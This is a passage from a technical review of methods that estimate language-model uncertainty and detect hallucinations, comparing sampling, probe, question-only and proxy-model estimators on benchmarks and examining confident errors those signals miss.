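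A linear probe trained on LLaMA 7B's hidden states reached 0.93 to 0.94 on a similar task. The in-context test needs no training, but it recovers only a small part of the information in the hidden states. The figures are also somewhat inflated because Ahdritz and colleagues left out tokens on which the larger model was moderately certain, and they measure whether a larger model would be confident, not whether the answer is right.

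### Misconceptions that survive every wording

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, studied how often different prompts change a model's answer to the same question. They call it "prompt multiplicity" when prompts give similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions. They report the share of questions in a benchmark on which at least two prompts produce different answers. They also compute, for each question, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer, and count the model as consistent on that question if the probability is at least 0.8. With ten prompts and two answers, a 9–1 split counts as consistent (0.82), but an 8–2 split does not (0.68).

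On Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, Llama-2-13B-Chat got about 35% right under every prompt, but its answers to 61% of the questions changed with the prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had the same accuracy, but its answers changed on only 31%. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2-13B-Chat's answers changed on 22% of the questions, and Ganesh and colleagues found that most of its errors were the same under every prompt.

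One question concerned treatment for a pregnant woman whose doctors were testing her for Lyme disease. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the options, Llama-3-8B's choice of drug changed with the order. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose tetracycline every time, despite its known risks in pregnancy. A system that checked for changed answers would catch Llama-3-8B's error but accept the one from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

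Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common detection methods measure consistency and not correctness. Across sixteen open models on TruthfulQA, average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is to the model) differed clearly between stable and unstable answers (p < 0.001) but not between right and wrong ones (p = 0.90). On Med-HALT, however, it differed clearly in both comparisons, so the conclusion is too strong as a general rule. Consistency is a useful guide to correctness when most errors come from guessing.

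The results on the two benchmarks may also differ partly because the prompts were changed in different ways. Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options on Med-HALT, but on TruthfulQA they shuffled only the worked examples before the question. They used paraphrases on a third benchmark, without checking that the meaning stayed the same. The models they tested date from 2021 to 2024 and have at most 30 billion parameters. Still, Feng and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, since DiverseAgentEntropy had its lowest AUROC on TruthfulQA for both of their models.

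### The cost of the extra calls

Expressing doubt doubles the number of answers needed. DINCo uses about ten calls, and DiverseAgentEntropy about 25. Inv-Entropy requires ten answers per round, so three rounds take 30 answers, plus the work of writing the rewordings.

How long the user waits depends on the number of calls and also on how many can run at the same time. Once DINCo has its distractors, the model can judge them all at once. DiverseAgentEntropy has to find perspectives, write questions, answer them, and then run an average of 2.5 rounds of exchanges, each of which depends on the one before.

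Judging a distractor takes a short prompt and a single token, so DINCo needs only 32% more computation than ten sampled answers. Self-consistency with 100 samples needs 7.6 times as much computation as DINCo. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a version that generates and judges the distractors in one step. It had similar calibration and needed only 10% more computation than ten samples, which is still many times what a single answer needs.

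## Doing the costly work before deployment

The methods in the last section repeat their extra calls for every question. Developers can instead do most of the computation once, before deployment, when they have questions with known answers and no users waiting. They can use adversarial prompts, answer keys and thousands of sampled answers to build a small estimator that later needs only ordinary input. A correctness probe learns from answers marked right or wrong. Other estimators learn from contrasting instructions, a score computed on generated text, or the sampled answers themselves.

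### Splitting the uncertainty about the next token

Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, use contrasting instructions. They start by defining the uncertainty about a single token. Let P* be the probabilities that an ideal model would give the possible next tokens, and P the probabilities that the actual model gives them. Then

total uncertainty = −Σ P* ln P = −Σ P* ln P* + Σ P* ln(P*/P).

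The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two distributions. The first part is the entropy of the ideal model, which is aleatoric because even a model with nothing left to learn would have it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is epistemic and is zero only if the two models agree.

Suppose a user asks when "the bridge over the Forth" opened. An ideal model might assign "18" (for 1890) and "19" (for 1964) a probability of 0.5 each, while the actual model assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. The total uncertainty is 0.916, of which 0.693 is aleatoric and 0.223 epistemic.

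An earlier definition swaps the two distributions, which makes the actual model's entropy the aleatoric part. Bakman and colleagues object that questions would then seem very ambiguous whenever a badly trained model made nearly random predictions.

P* is unknown, so they approximate the ideal model by the actual model with a perfect prompt, meaning the text that, placed before every question, would bring the model's probabilities as close as possible to P* on average. The prompt changes the model's hidden states but not its weights. The approximation is more plausible when the user supplies a document, because a better prompt can make a model read more carefully, but a single prompt is unlikely to supply all the dates that a model never learned.

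### What the bound proves

Finding the perfect prompt would mean searching through every possible text. Bakman and colleagues avoid the search by proving a limit on the epistemic part. Let h and h* be the final hidden states of the actual and the ideal model, and W the matrix that turns a hidden state into logits, so that z = Wh. Substituting the softmax formula into the divergence gives

divergence = Σ P*(i) × (z*(i) − z(i)) + ln Σ exp(z(i)) − ln Σ exp(z*(i)).

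The first sum is an average of differences between logits, so it can't exceed the length of the vector z* − z. The remaining difference can't exceed that length either, because the logarithm of a sum of exponentials never changes faster than its inputs. Therefore

divergence ≤ 2‖z* − z‖ ≤ 2‖W‖ × ‖h* − h‖,

where ‖W‖ is the most that W can stretch a vector.

The result means that a model whose hidden state is close to the ideal one has little epistemic uncertainty, but a model whose hidden state is far from it may also have little. For example, logits of 12 and 10 give the same probabilities as logits of 3 and 1, so the divergence between the two distributions is zero. If W is the identity matrix, the hidden states are 12.7 apart and the bound is 25.5. Bakman and colleagues say the distance is sufficient for comparing questions because ‖W‖ is fixed, but an upper bound doesn't have to rank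 questions in the same order as the quantity it bounds.

Any hidden state is a weighted sum of directions, so the distance between the two models' hidden states depends on how much their coefficients differ for each direction. Many researchers believe that high-level concepts correspond roughly to single directions. If so, some of these differences are interpretable, such as how much less honest the actual model is than the ideal one.

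The proof doesn't show which directions matter. For questions about a supplied document, Bakman and colleagues hypothesized that three do: whether the model relies on the document or on its memory, whether it understands the document, and whether it is honest, meaning it doesn't deliberately give a false answer.

### From "be a liar" to three dot products

To find each direction, Bakman and colleagues ran the model on 256 questions with two versions of the prompt.

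| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | "Be honest" | "Be a liar" |
| Context reliance | Use only the document | Ignore the document and use your own knowledge |
| Context comprehension | The document with the correct answer added | The document alone |

The instruction to lie resembles the adversarial prompts that make models change their answers, but here the software feeds the model the same answer under both instructions. It then subtracts one set of hidden states from the other. For each layer, principal component analysis reduces the 256 differences to the single direction along which they vary most. For each feature, the software keeps the layer that best predicts which of the 256 answers are right.

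Once deployed, the model gets an ordinary prompt and writes its answer. The software averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens and takes the dot product of this average with each of the three directions. The score is a weighted sum of the three dot products, with weights fitted to the same 256 marked answers.

Bakman and colleagues assume that the ideal amount of each feature is a fixed multiple of the actual amount, so the calculation never uses the ideal model's hidden state. They fit the multiples to predict whether the model's answers are correct, which makes their estimator, Feature Gaps, a correctness classifier with three inputs. They used the theory to decide where to look for those inputs, but only the test results show whether the inputs work.

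### Results with 256 marked answers

The tests used 1,000 questions from each of three sets: Qasper (scientific papers), HotpotQA (with its Wikipedia passages supplied) and NarrativeQA (long stories). The table gives the PRR of Feature Gaps, semantic entropy from five samples, and SAPLMA, a classifier trained on full hidden states with the same 256 labels.

| Model and question set | Feature Gaps | SAPLMA | Semantic entropy |
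|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Qasper | 0.649 | 0.599 | 0.427 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.666 | 0.530 | 0.476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NarrativeQA | 0.597 | 0.473 | 0.519 |
| Mistral-7B, Qasper | 0.597 | 0.444 | 0.516 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 0.542 | 0.532 | 0.421 |
| Mistral-7B, NarrativeQA | 0.385 | 0.538 | 0.544 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qasper | 0.585 | 0.591 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.626 | 0.579 | 0.358 |
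| Qwen2.5-7B, NarrativeQA | 0.510 | 0.451 | 0.475 |

Feature Gaps had the highest average PRR of the three, 0.573 compared with 0.526 for SAPLMA. Their AUROC scores were closer, at 0.733 and 0.721.

The clear failure is Mistral-7B on NarrativeQA. Bakman and colleagues blame the length of the stories, since 13.3% of the inputs exceed the 32,000 tokens the model can handle. This can't be the whole explanation, because SAPLMA reached 0.538 using the same model's hidden states on the same questions. The hidden states still contained a usable signal, but the three chosen directions missed most of it.

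Combining the three features mainly protects against picking the wrong one, since no single feature works everywhere. For Llama on HotpotQA, comprehension alone had a PRR of 0.668, as good as all three together. On NarrativeQA, context reliance had a PRR of −0.169 for the same model, which is worse than rejecting answers at random.

The contrast between instructions matters more. With Qwen on Qasper, directions taken from contrasting pairs had a PRR of 0.585, compared with 0.179 for three random directions and −0.036 for directions taken only from the "be honest" kind of prompt.

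Bakman and colleagues also tried fewer labels and concluded that 64 are enough to beat other methods. Their results support this more strongly for Llama than for the other two models. With 64 labels, their method's PRR for Mistral on Qasper fell to 0.383, below the 0.512 scored by the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no labels.

Feature Gaps held up better than SAPLMA when trained on one question set and tested on another. But all three sets supply a document, so the result doesn't show that the directions would transfer to questions without one. For the Forth Bridge question, the model would have no document to rely on or understand, so two of the three features would lose their meaning. The derivation applies to any task, but a developer would have to find and test new features. The score is also available only after the answer is written, so it can't help decide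 which model should answer.

### Learning a score from the question's text

MetaUE, the question-only predictor from Zhu and colleagues, gives its score before the answer. A ready-made encoder turns the question into a vector, along with any passage supplied with it. A small network with two layers then turns the vector into a number. Only the small network is trainable. Its target is the early-stopped Logit Magnitude of the answer that the language model gave to each training question, and training minimises

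average of (predicted score − Logit Magnitude)².

The training targets don't require an answer key, but Zhu and colleagues did use some marked answers to choose the training settings by AUROC on validation questions. Training on correctness itself gave better predictions than training on Logit Magnitude, so developers who avoid marked answers give up some predictive accuracy.

The table compares MetaUE's AUROC with that of Logit Magnitude computed from the full answer.

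| Model | CoQA, MetaUE | CoQA, full answer | NewsQA, MetaUE | NewsQA, full answer | emrQA, MetaUE | emrQA, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.724 | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.775 |
| Gemma4-4B | 0.709 | 0.733 | 0.617 | 0.704 | 0.719 | 0.775 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.807 | 0.855 | 0.717 | 0.759 | 0.717 | 0.761 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.679 | 0.756 | 0.582 | 0.739 | 0.643 | 0.651 |

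MetaUE trails in every column, and by the most on NewsQA with Llama3-8B. Poor training targets can't explain that gap, since Logit Magnitude itself did well there. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the encoder may suit newer models better than Llama3, and that long news articles cause uncertainty that a single vector for the prompt can't capture. The choice of encoder does affect performance. For Qwen3.5-4B on NewsQA, the AUROC ranged from 0.618 to 0.736 across six encoders.

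### What the text can reveal about one model's gaps

MetaUE does not use the internal state of the model that will answer. It learns about that model only from the training scores, so it can identify subjects where the model is weak but not an isolated gap in its knowledge. For example, a model may have learned when the Forth Bridge opened but not when the Tay Bridge did. If the encoder places the two questions close together, MetaUE will give them nearly the same score.

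*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* separates question-side information from model-side information. Question-side information, such as the subject or format, is the same for every model. For example, a question with two options is easier than an open one because a guess is right half the time. Model-side information concerns whether a particular model has the fact. The paper estimates the model-side contribution by subtracting what a predictor could achieve using only question-side information. MetaUE's input contains only question-side information.

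Zhu and colleagues tested whether MetaUE transfers between models by training it on scores from Gemma4-4B and using it to predict errors by Qwen3.5-4B. The AUROC on CoQA was 0.719, compared with 0.724 after training on Qwen's own scores, and the losses on the other two datasets were at most 0.012. They count this as a strength, since one predictor can serve several models. The small losses also suggest that the predictor had mostly learned which questions are hard for both models. Training on Qwen's scores and predicting Gemma's errors led to larger losses, between 0.034 and 0.062, so the training scores do contain some information specific to the individual model.

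Transfer between subjects was worse. For Qwen3.5-4B, a predictor trained on news questions had an AUROC of 0.545 on medical records, compared with 0.733 for one trained on medical records.

### Replacing thirty-two samples with one pass

A predictor that also reads the answering model's hidden state has some model-side information. Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, trained one to reproduce the spread of sampled answers. For each of 4,000 questions, they sampled 32 answers and turned each into a vector that represents its meaning. They then trained a small network to predict, from the hidden state at the question's last token, where those vectors would fall. The network's output is a mixture of bell-shaped clouds, and its uncertainty score is

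H₂ = −ln ∫ q(z)² dz,

where q is the predicted density. The integral is large when the density is concentrated in one place. The same formula for separate answers is −ln Σ p², which gives 0 if all the answers agree and 0.78 for shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

Phillips and colleagues compared five methods on seven models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Method | Before deployment | For each question in use | TriviaQA | MMLU |
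|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | nothing | 32 answers, compared in pairs | 0.804 | 0.663 |
| Spread of answer vectors | nothing | 32 answers | 0.699 | 0.647 |
| Semantic self-distillation | 32 answers per training question | one pass | 0.708 | 0.623 |
| Probe trained on semantic entropy | 32 answers per training question, compared in pairs | one pass | 0.759 | 0.628 |
| Probe trained on correctness | marked answers | one pass | 0.771 | 0.679 |

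On TriviaQA, the network did slightly better than the samples it learned from. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to smoothing. If a model gives the same wrong answer 32 times, the spread is zero, but the network can still give the question a high uncertainty score because the model's answers to similar questions varied.

The probe trained on correctness did better than the network on both sets and needs only one answer per training question. Developers who have an answer key therefore have little reason to distil samples if they only want to predict errors. The predicted density can also score a particular answer, but it is much better at detecting off-topic answers than wrong ones. For most models, it separated a model's own answer from an answer to a different question with an AUROC above 0.95, but it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.62.

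### A trained stand-in for a closed model

Hidden states are unavailable for a closed model, but a small open model can process the closed model's answers and supply logits of its own. Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, train such a proxy in three steps:

1. They take 100 prompts, half from the question set they will test on and half from general conversations, and collect 15 answers to each from the closed model. One answer uses a temperature near zero. They keep it and the nine usable answers most similar to it.
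2. They train Llama3-3B to predict these 1,000 answers token by token, adjusting only a small set of added weights.
3. At the same time, they train a second network, based on GPT-2, to tell the closed model's answers from the proxy's. The proxy gets an extra reward for answers that the second network can't tell apart.

"Adversarial" here means that the two networks are trained against each other, not that the method uses adversarial prompts. Keeping only the most similar answers trains the proxy on what the closed model typically writes, but discards much of the disagreement that sampling would have revealed.

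At run time, the system needs the user's question, one answer from the closed model, and one pass of the proxy over both, in which the proxy generates no text. For each token of the answer, the software measures how evenly the proxy's largest logits are spread and multiplies the result by the logit-based measure of epistemic uncertainty that Zhou and colleagues use. It then averages these products over the most uncertain fifth of the tokens.

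With GPT-4 as the closed model, the AUROC was 0.808 on TruthfulQA, 0.699 on the biomedical set BioASQ and 0.689 on TriviaQA. The best method that sampled ten answers reached 0.661, 0.658 and 0.576 on the same sets. The 0.576 on TriviaQA is surprisingly low, since semantic entropy reached 0.813 on that set for GPT-4o-mini in Kang and colleagues' tests. Cui and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers vary less and may have weakened the comparison.

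Most of the proxy's success doesn't come from the distillation. The table gives AUROCs on TruthfulQA for the same Llama3-3B before and after training.

| Closed or target model | Untrained proxy | Trained proxy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.778 | 0.808 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 0.780 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.723 | 0.748 |

Training added 0.02 to 0.03, about the same as the uncertainty in the trained proxy's figures. An ordinary small model that processes the answer already provides most of the signal, at least on this set of questions.

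### Using an open model without training it

Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *Proxy Confidence*, skip the training altogether. They study agents, which are models that act by calling software tools, and have an open model such as Qwen3-32B process each proposed call in one pass. One of their scores compares the probability of a value in the call with and without the user's request:

score = ln P(value, given the request) − ln P(value, without the request).

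If a setting such as "normal priority" has a probability of 0.6 with the request and 0.5 without it, the score is only 0.18, because the value is likely even without the request. An order number with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.001 scores 6.4.

In one family of closed models, 94% to 96% of repeated calls were identical, so agreement among five samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62. The open model's scores reached 0.72 to 0.77. Calls varied more in another family, where agreement reached 0.76 to 0.81 and the open model had no clear advantage.

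These results are encouraging for developers who can't sample or train, but a tool call is easier to check than a fact. The open model can compare an order number with the user's request, but it can't check when the Forth Bridge opened unless it has learned the date.

A proxy may therefore measure its own agreement with the answer more than the closed model's uncertainty. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, found signs of this when they used open models to explain closed ones. The models' predictions matched partly because the models agreed on the answers, rather than because they were similarly confident. A small proxy could then flag a correct but obscure date as uncertain because only the larger model had learned it, and accept a misconception that both had learned.

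### When the preparation pays off

Preparation is worthwhile if the system answers enough questions. A method that needs G generated answers beforehand and saves s answers per question breaks even after G/s questions. The table assumes that the alternative is to sample ten extra answers for each question.

| Method | Answers generated beforehand | Questions to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Feature Gaps | 256 | 26 |
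| Distribution-aligned adversarial distillation | at least 1,500 | 150 |
| MetaUE, on CoQA | 108,647, mostly partial | about 9,000 |
| Semantic self-distillation | 128,000 | 12,800 |

A popular assistant would pass even the highest of these figures within a day. The figures leave out marking answers, training, and the compute needed to run an encoder or proxy alongside the assistant. However, sampling may take less extra compute than the table shows. Phillips and colleagues point out that developers who train a model by reinforcement learning already generate many answers to each question and can reuse them.

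Developers have to repeat the preparation when the model changes, because the directions, scores and samples all come from one version of it. The questions change too, and a threshold set during development may not suit the new ones even if the ranking is still accurate. Phillips and colleagues advise developers to test the predictor on held-out questions and not to use it if the predicted spread doesn't track the spread of real samples. For some of their seven models, the hidden state at the end of the question poorly predicted how much the answers would vary.

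## Confident errors that question-only signals miss

The methods described so far look for signs of doubt, such as a low probability or disagreement between samples. But a model can also give a wrong answer with high probability and repeat it in every sample. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name and Chicago appear together in many texts, so the model has learned a strong link between them.

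If the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.95, there is a 60% chance that ten samples will all be Chicago, making the semantic entropy zero.

### Confident guesses from learned associations

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created such links to study them under controlled conditions. They invented 20,000 people with attributes such as a birth city and an employer, and trained small models on half of them. With probability ρ, a person's surname determined the attribute. Otherwise, they drew the attribute at random. Some detection methods worked well at ρ = 0, but most of them failed at ρ = 0.9, including a probe on hidden states.

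Question-only signals can miss confident errors even when the model is well calibrated. Suppose that 90% of the people called Petrov in the training data were born in Moscow, and a user asks about a Petrov who is not in the data. A model that answers "Moscow" with a probability of 0.9 is well calibrated if 90% of the Petrovs outside the data were also born there. But its wrong answers have the same probability as its right ones, so the AUROC on these questions is 0.5.

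The ρ of real training data is unknown, so Wang and colleagues used Wikipedia to estimate how strongly a question and an answer are linked. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's entities and those in the model's answer by the number that mention either. On SimpleQA, models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3 stated higher confidence and gave more consistent answers when this overlap was greater. The higher confidence could be partly justified, because many right answers probably also have high overlap.

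The detection results are stronger evidence of a problem. For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, Wang and colleagues could also test methods that use token probabilities, attention patterns or probes. Most of these methods were barely better than guessing on the questions with the greatest overlap.

### Errors repeated in every sample

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines an error as self-consistent if the model's most probable answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same wrong meaning. It compares how well several methods distinguish right answers from these errors and from errors that vary between samples. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ.

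| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because these are defined as errors whose samples agree. Its AUROC can even fall below 0.5, because the samples vary for some correct answers. Every method in the other rows also did worse on self-consistent errors, and those results are more informative.

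In tests of Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on SciQ, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repeated sampling could therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes.

The method in the last row uses a second model that reads the first model's answer. This helps because different models tend to make different self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

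### High certainty on questions the model can answer

Some confident errors concern facts that the model states correctly when the prompt is different. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, measured how often this happens, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, repeated the test with a wider range of prompts. Both studies use three steps:

1. The model answers a question six times after seeing three worked examples, once by always picking the most probable token and five times at a temperature of 0.5. If all six answers match the reference exactly, the researchers count the model as knowing the answer.
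2. The model answers the same question after a different introduction and a single worked example. A wrong answer now counts as a hallucination despite knowledge.
3. The researchers measure the model's certainty in the wrong answer and compare it with a threshold.

In *HACK*, the models answered about two-thirds of TriviaQA questions and one-third of Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) correctly all six times. Fewer than 6% of questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

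One introduction in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* sounds like a child asking for help with a school project. The other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* added instructions to be truthful and 56 more natural prompts, which human annotators rated as neutral. With the new introductions, models gave wrong answers to between 3.7% and 13.9% of the questions they knew, depending on the model, question set and kind of prompt. When an introduction told Llama-3.1-8B to be "meticulously accurate", the model changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

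The researchers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next highest, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they took equal numbers of wrong and right answers and chose the threshold that minimised the total of wrong answers above it and right answers below it. Suppose three wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three right ones have 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 misplaces only the wrong answer at 0.9, so one of the three wrong answers counts as a high-certainty hallucination.

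In *HACK*, between 9% and 43% of the hallucinations that occurred even though the model knew the answer were above the certainty threshold. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the share was 39.6% when certainty was measured by token probability and 20.0% when it was measured by semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the shares were 17.6% and 11.2%, respectively.

These percentages are shares of the model's errors on known questions, not of all its answers. The more natural prompts led Mistral-7B to give wrong answers to 4.9% of the questions it knew in TriviaQA and 9.2% in Natural Questions. When certainty is measured by token probability, high-certainty errors therefore occurred on roughly 1% of known questions in TriviaQA and 4% in Natural Questions.

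Instruction training can make a model more confident in its errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues studied cases where a model hallucinates even though it knows the correct answer. About 20% of these hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in Mistral-7B, and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version.

Answering a question correctly six times is only indirect evidence that a model has learned the fact. To check the "known" label, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal state to push it towards the pattern seen in right answers. Steering adds no facts, so it should help mainly when the model already has the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of TriviaQA errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had got wrong all six times. This difference supports the label, although most errors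 on known questions remained.

Methods that relied on the model's certainty caught many ordinary hallucinations but far fewer of the high-certainty ones. A probe on hidden states lost much less accuracy, and adding more high-certainty errors to its training data helped further. However, the researchers produced these errors by changing the prompt, so the results may not match those for questions that users ask. The largest model tested had 27 billion parameters.

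### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues use the term "associated hallucinations" for errors that depend on a learned link to the subject of the question, such as the link between Obama and Chicago. They call errors made with little knowledge of the subject "unassociated hallucinations", and give the example of a model that names Portland as the birthplace of Brenda Johnston.

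To tell them apart, they block attention from the subject's name. Attention is the mechanism that carries information from one token to later ones, so blocking it prevents the rest of the computation from using the name. They then measure how much the next-token probabilities change. If P is the distribution before blocking, Q the distribution after it, and M their average, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

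JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the model gives Chicago a probability of 0.9 before blocking and 0.5 after it, with the rest on one other city. The divergence is 0.10. If Portland has the same probability before and after, the divergence is 0. An error counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for right answers.

Llama-3-8B completed 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. It got 3,506 right. The errors were 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The table gives the AUROC of several detection methods for each kind of hallucination.

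| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on the subject's hidden state | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The probes, answer probability and popularity have AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.69 for associated hallucinations and 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject rather than whether the answer is true.

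Associated hallucinations are more common for popular subjects, with popularity measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least popular group, 5% of answers were right, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most popular group, 52% were right, 14% were associated hallucinations and 34% were unassociated ones. Even if a system removed every unassociated hallucination from the most popular group and kept every right answer, about 21% of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

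Attention to the subject is as strong for associated hallucinations as for right answers, partly because Cheang and colleagues used attention blocking to define associated hallucinations. They acknowledge this and offer other evidence. Disturbing the hidden states of the subject or the last token also had a similar effect on both kinds of answer.

The definition may also make the errors harder to detect, because it includes only those that depend on the subject at least as much as an average right answer does. Blocking attention can change a concentrated distribution more than a spread-out one, so the test may favour errors to which the model assigned high probability. The low AUROCs therefore describe errors selected to resemble right answers in at least one respect.

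### Why probes can transfer and still miss these errors

The probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, trained on TriviaQA, also predicted errors about cities and birth years fairly well. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind, so the probes could still detect associated hallucinations poorly if most errors are not associated hallucinations.

In the test with Llama-3-8B, 16% of the errors were associated. At the AUROCs of the last-token probe, the average would be

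0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89.

A developer who saw only this figure would not notice how poorly the probe detects associated hallucinations. The calculation is somewhat optimistic because it uses a separate probe for each kind of hallucination. A single probe trained on a mixture of both had an AUROC of about 0.8.

A probe that has learned to detect recall can transfer between question sets, because missing knowledge causes errors in all of them. But it will still give high scores to familiar subjects when the model recalls the wrong thing, as may have happened with A. A. Milne's birth year.

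Hidden states probably reflect more than recall. In Tan and colleagues' tests, probes trained on one question set detected self-consistent errors in the other with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.79, well above chance. Those errors only had to be repeated, whereas Cheang and colleagues' associated hallucinations also had to depend strongly on the subject. Some self-consistent errors may therefore leave more evidence in the hidden state than those hallucinations did.

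### Forty-six estimators on four benchmarks

The link between uncertainty and hallucination also depends on the task. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested 46 estimators with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat models.

| Benchmark | What counts as an error | Link with uncertainty |
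|---|---|---|
| PreciseWikiQA | A wrong short answer from memory | Useful for most estimators |
| LongWiki | A long answer with too little supported information | Useful for some, including methods that look for contradictions between samples |
| NonExistentRefusal | Accepting that an invented thing exists | Depends on the estimator and the model |
| RAGTruth | A statement that the supplied text does not support | Weak for most estimators |

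PreciseWikiQA comes closest to testing factual questions asked without a document, such as when the Forth Bridge opened. All six families of estimators had an average AUROC above 0.5 on it. RAGTruth counts even a true statement as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support the statement. A model may well be confident in such a statement because it learned the fact in training.

For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the best predictor of hallucination was the length of the answer, with an AUROC of 0.75. The best uncertainty estimator, which was based on attention, reached 0.69. The share of answers with a hallucination rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest, partly because a longer answer has more room for an unsupported statement. Within each fifth, length predicted hallucination barely better than guessing.

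A good result on one benchmark is little help in choosing an estimator for another. With the model held fixed, the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between benchmarks was 0.09 to 0.13, so two estimators keep the same order only about 55% of the time. Between models, the correlation was 0.66 on PreciseWikiQA and 0.71 on LongWiki, so developers can rely more on results from another model than from another task. However, all three models date from 2023, and Agnimo and colleagues did not separate confident errors from the rest.

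### Answers that a model stores but does not produce

Newer models have learned many facts that they fail to state when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers gave each model the original text up to the point where the answer appears, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted a fact as encoded if the model was right in most of eight attempts at either task.

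The models then answered four questions about each fact without the text. Two asked for the fact in its original direction and two reversed it. For example, a model may say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to answer all four questions correctly in most attempts.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% when they answered without reasoning. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. The strongest models encoded popular and obscure facts at rates only a few percentage points apart, but their recall rates for the two often differed by more than 25 points.

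The definitions account for some of the gap between encoding and recall. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four would fail at least one of them 34% of the time. Calderon and colleagues also didn't measure uncertainty, so we can't tell from their results how many of the wrong answers were confident.

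*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) supports the idea that a model can store the right answer and still give a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson examined cases where eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters each, failed to choose the first token of the right answer. They checked whether that token had stronger support in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight answers to similar questions.

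Three methods were used to read the middle layers. The most direct one applies the model's final step to an earlier hidden state, as Internal Confidence does. It put the right token ahead in 23% to 42% of failures. A trained probe found the right token in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for a control probe trained on random labels. With eight alternatives, chance would give 11%. All three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures, so the evidence for any particular answer is weaker than the separate percentages suggest.

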